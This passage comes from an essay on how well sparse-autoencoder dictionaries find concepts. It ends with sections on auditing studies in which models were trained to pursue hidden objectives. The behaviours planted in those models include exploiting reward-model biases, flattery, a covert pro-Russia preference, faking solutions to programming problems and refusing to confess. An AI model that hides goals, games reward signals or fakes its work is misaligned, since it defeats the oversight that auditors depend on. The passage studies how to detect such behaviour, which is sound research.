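For example, headlines about uncomfortable or embarrassing situations got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. The prompted language model predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the dictionary, but partly by using hypotheses such as disappointment with the dining experience, which is almost the same thing as the rating.

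Many of the findings also added to earlier research. A larger run on the speeches produced 100 hypotheses. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained so after the researchers controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as partisan. All 15 significant findings about headlines remained significant after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier project that had used a language model.

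We can't tell from these results how many concepts the method missed. The number it found depends partly on how many candidates the researchers requested. For the speeches, 20 candidates produced 15 significant hypotheses and 100 produced 33. Comparing predictions from the hypotheses with predictions from the full embeddings could show how much predictive information is missing, but not how many concepts, because one strong concept or a hundred weak ones could account for the same shortfall.

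In another set of tests, Movva and colleagues chose the answers themselves, so they could count misses. They took Wikipedia articles that people had sorted into detailed topics, marked an article as positive if it belonged to any of five topics, and used the method to identify what the positive articles were about. It recovered two of the topics exactly and came close on the other three, proposing New York State highways, for example, when the topic was roads across the Northeast. The average F1 between proposed and true topics was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the topic model. With 15 topics, the scores were 0.47 and 0.40.

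These tests favor common concepts because the researchers always used the most frequent topics. The five Wikipedia topics made up 15 percent of about 12,000 articles, or roughly 360 articles each. A topic with only five articles might have had no latent. Success at discovery, like success at probing, can therefore be hard to extrapolate to rarer concepts, even when the answers are known.

A failed search does not always indicate a gap in the dictionary, because the selection step can also miss a concept for which the dictionary has a good latent. Suppose Republicans use a certain argument more than Democrats in speeches about energy, and Democrats use it more in speeches about health. Across all speeches, these differences could cancel, and the regression would ignore the latent. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends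 the method so that researchers can account for variables such as policy area when selecting latents.

### Rhyme planning and addition

Movva and colleagues used a dictionary to study text, but an auditor would want to know which concepts a model uses while it works. Peng and colleagues' other main example is 2025 research by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a language model produces particular answers. The method Lindsey and colleagues used differed slightly from an SAE but also produced sparse, readable latents.

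In one case, the model wrote a rhyming couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". As soon as it finished the first line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active. This suggested that the model had already planned the second line's ending, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One active latent represented a final digit of 5 and another represented adding roughly 40 and roughly 50, and together they led to the answer, 95.

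Few people would have thought to train a probe for either addition latent, so both are good examples of finding something unanticipated. Such findings also depended on precise latents. As Peng and colleagues point out, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned the word "rabbit" from a latent for animals in general.

But each case explains how the model handled only one prompt. The interventions support the claim that the model plans its rhymes, but they don't show how many other features contributed without having a readable latent. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need to draw prompts at random and report how often the latents explained the answer.

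### Searching model outputs and training data

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one dictionary to analyze text from many sources. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value of each of 65,536 latents. They could then find latents that fired more often in one collection of texts than in another, or pairs of latents that often occurred together. They also used the latents to group texts and to search for texts with a given property, such as those showing a model stuck in a repetitive loop.

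Their best example of discovery comes from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open language model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the replies. The researchers read those examples and found that replies to math problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase, whereas a comparable Llama model never used it. Tulu-3 even used it for some coding problems that had several parts and involved a character. A language model that searched the same data had not found the pattern.

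Jiang and colleagues did not foresee the phrase, but the people who created the data had asked for it in their formatting instructions. The discovery also shows how well a check without the dictionary can work, since the final evidence was what Tulu-3 wrote. Nobody knows how many other accidental patterns the search missed in those 10,000 examples.

The dictionary did fairly well on data with known answers. Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from different genres and replies written in different tones. They scored how closely the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same concept and 0.5 for a related one. The average was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. They also hid 10 generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The dictionary recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only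 in some of ten shuffled versions of the data. The planted combinations were rare in the collection, but they were made of familiar concepts for which a dictionary is likely to have latents.

About 4,000 of the dictionary's latents had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary, had removed many features related to harmful content. If so, an auditor who relied on the descriptions could miss the concepts that matter most, even if the dictionary had originally captured them.

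Language models may also be stronger competitors than these results suggest. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an adapted version of the dictionary method with an improved method that used only language models. Each method described how two models differed, based on the models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. On 500 further prompts, the two methods' descriptions were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The dictionary tended to pick up details such as the characters used to draw tables, while the language models described broader habits.

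Kempf and colleagues knew the right answer in two of their three comparisons. One model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that its advice was harmful. Only the language-model method detected that its replies were also far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The other model had learned to assume that its user was female, and neither method detected this. The researchers found that few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and that it never appeared explicitly in the model's replies.

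No dictionary could have found the assumption in text that did not express it, so this failure is poor evidence about coverage. Kempf and colleagues note that their framework evaluates only the differences a method reports and can't assess whether it missed others. Planting a behavior partly solves that problem, because the experimenter knows at least one thing the investigator should find.

### An audit for a hidden objective

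In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams search a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for a planted objective without knowing what it was. The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

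They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The teams had to identify this aim and more than 90 percent of the preferences.

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, dictionaries | Found the objective | 1.5 |
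| 2 | Model, training data, dictionaries | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, no dictionaries | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

The researcher with the fastest solution gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents that fired. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher reached one for biases in reward models. The training texts that activated it included some of the invented documents, which revealed the objective.

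This result may be weaker evidence for dictionaries than it first appeared. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence for a semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to the query. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, although only one document in 10,000 was invented. The search used a small, separate model and no information from inside the audited model. The latent might therefore have been responding to the sentence's topic rather than revealing something hidden in the model.

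The researchers then searched with examples of the behavior instead of descriptions. Semantic search usually failed on these, but latents often worked. In one example, the model answered a question about wedding rings and needlessly added gold's atomic number, another habit it believed reward models scored highly. A latent for reward-model bias ranked 18th out of a million on that text. Another such latent fired on more than 90 percent of the markers that begin the assistant's turn, so an auditor could have found it without noticing any strange behavior. This is better evidence that a dictionary can reveal hidden knowledge, but by then the researchers knew what they were looking for.

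The audit gives little information about coverage in general. It involved only one objective, so the three teams that found it provide evidence about a single concept. The dictionaries were also trained on the invented documents, which discussed the objective explicitly. This probably made it easier to learn a latent for it, whereas a real objective might never appear in writing.

Even here, a small change in the training data affected the quality of the relevant latents. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary and invented documents had better latents for the biases than dictionaries trained on a mixture with 3.4 percent chat data. For harmful intent, Smith and colleagues had found that more chat data helped, so an auditor who doesn't know what the problem is can't know which mixture would reveal it.

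### Audits of many planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) created 56 models with planted behaviors to compare auditing tools on more than one case. The 14 behaviors include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behavior in four ways, training Llama 3.3 70B on either documents that described the behavior or conversations that demonstrated it, and then using either a milder or a stronger method to train it not to confess.

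The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It identified the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only converse with the model, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete. The sparse dictionary helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

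The dictionary did help in one case, with one of several models that were skeptical of regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws on AI. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, whose latents for AI governance and regulation gave the agent topics to ask about. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

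All 16 runs used the same dictionary, so a missing latent can't explain the eight failures. Similarly, for a model that faked programming solutions, the dictionary showed latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For a dictionary to help, the behavior must leave a trace in the activations the auditor collects, the dictionary must have a relevant latent, and the auditor must notice it and draw the right conclusion. If each of these four things independently happened 80 percent of the time, 41 percent of audits would succeed. A dictionary that always had a relevant latent would raise that only to 51 percent.

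The setup also put the dictionary at a disadvantage. The tool showed the agent only the latents that fired on 50 general prompts, which might never bring out a behavior that depends on context. For example, neither the dictionary nor any other tool that used the model's internals revealed that some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Goodfire had also trained the dictionary on the original Llama model, so the dictionary could reveal a planted behavior only through latents for concepts that Llama already had. The teams in the earlier audit, by contrast, had dictionaries trained on the altered model.

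These results are evidence that current dictionaries add little to this kind of automated audit, at least with an agent of this ability. They are much weaker evidence about how many of the planted behaviors had a latent.

### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

Software engineers have long faced a similar question. In a method called fault seeding, they plant errors in a program, have testers look for errors, and use the share of planted errors found to estimate how many natural ones remain. If they plant $M$ errors, and the testers find $m$ of these and $n$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural errors is

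$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{M}{m}$$

For example, if testers find 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 natural ones, the estimate is 50 natural errors in total, of which 20 are undiscovered. This estimate is correct only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the testers find natural errors half as often as planted ones, there are 100 natural errors, and 70 are undiscovered.

The same assumption is doubtful for planted behaviors in language models, because how easy a behavior is to find depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent in AuditBench found 51.3 percent of behaviors when the models had learned them from documents and had the milder training against confession. It found 22.2 percent when models had learned the same 14 behaviors from conversations and had the stronger training. Suppose auditors find 12 natural problems in a new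 model. The higher rate would imply about 23 problems in total and the lower rate about 54, leaving an estimated 11 or 42 undiscovered.

It is unclear whether natural problems are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which would make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that develop gradually from many sources. But they also trained their models to resist questioning, whereas a natural flaw might not be concealed. Marks and colleagues likewise warn that their model's explicit training documents may have made the audit too easy, and that training the model to be secretive may have been unrealistic.

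Like labeled concepts, planted behaviors include only what people have thought of and can describe. There are also only 14 of them. Even if they were a random sample of all natural behaviors, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Training more versions of the same behaviors would not reduce that margin much.

Researchers could learn more from the same audits by also counting the problems they did not plant. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that the original Llama model had quirks, which the agent may sometimes have reported instead of the planted behavior. If two auditors with very different methods independently confirmed such quirks, capture-recapture would give a rough estimate, probably too low, of how many both had missed. The estimate would at least be based on natural behaviors, and researchers could check which of the confirmed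 quirks had a latent in the dictionary.
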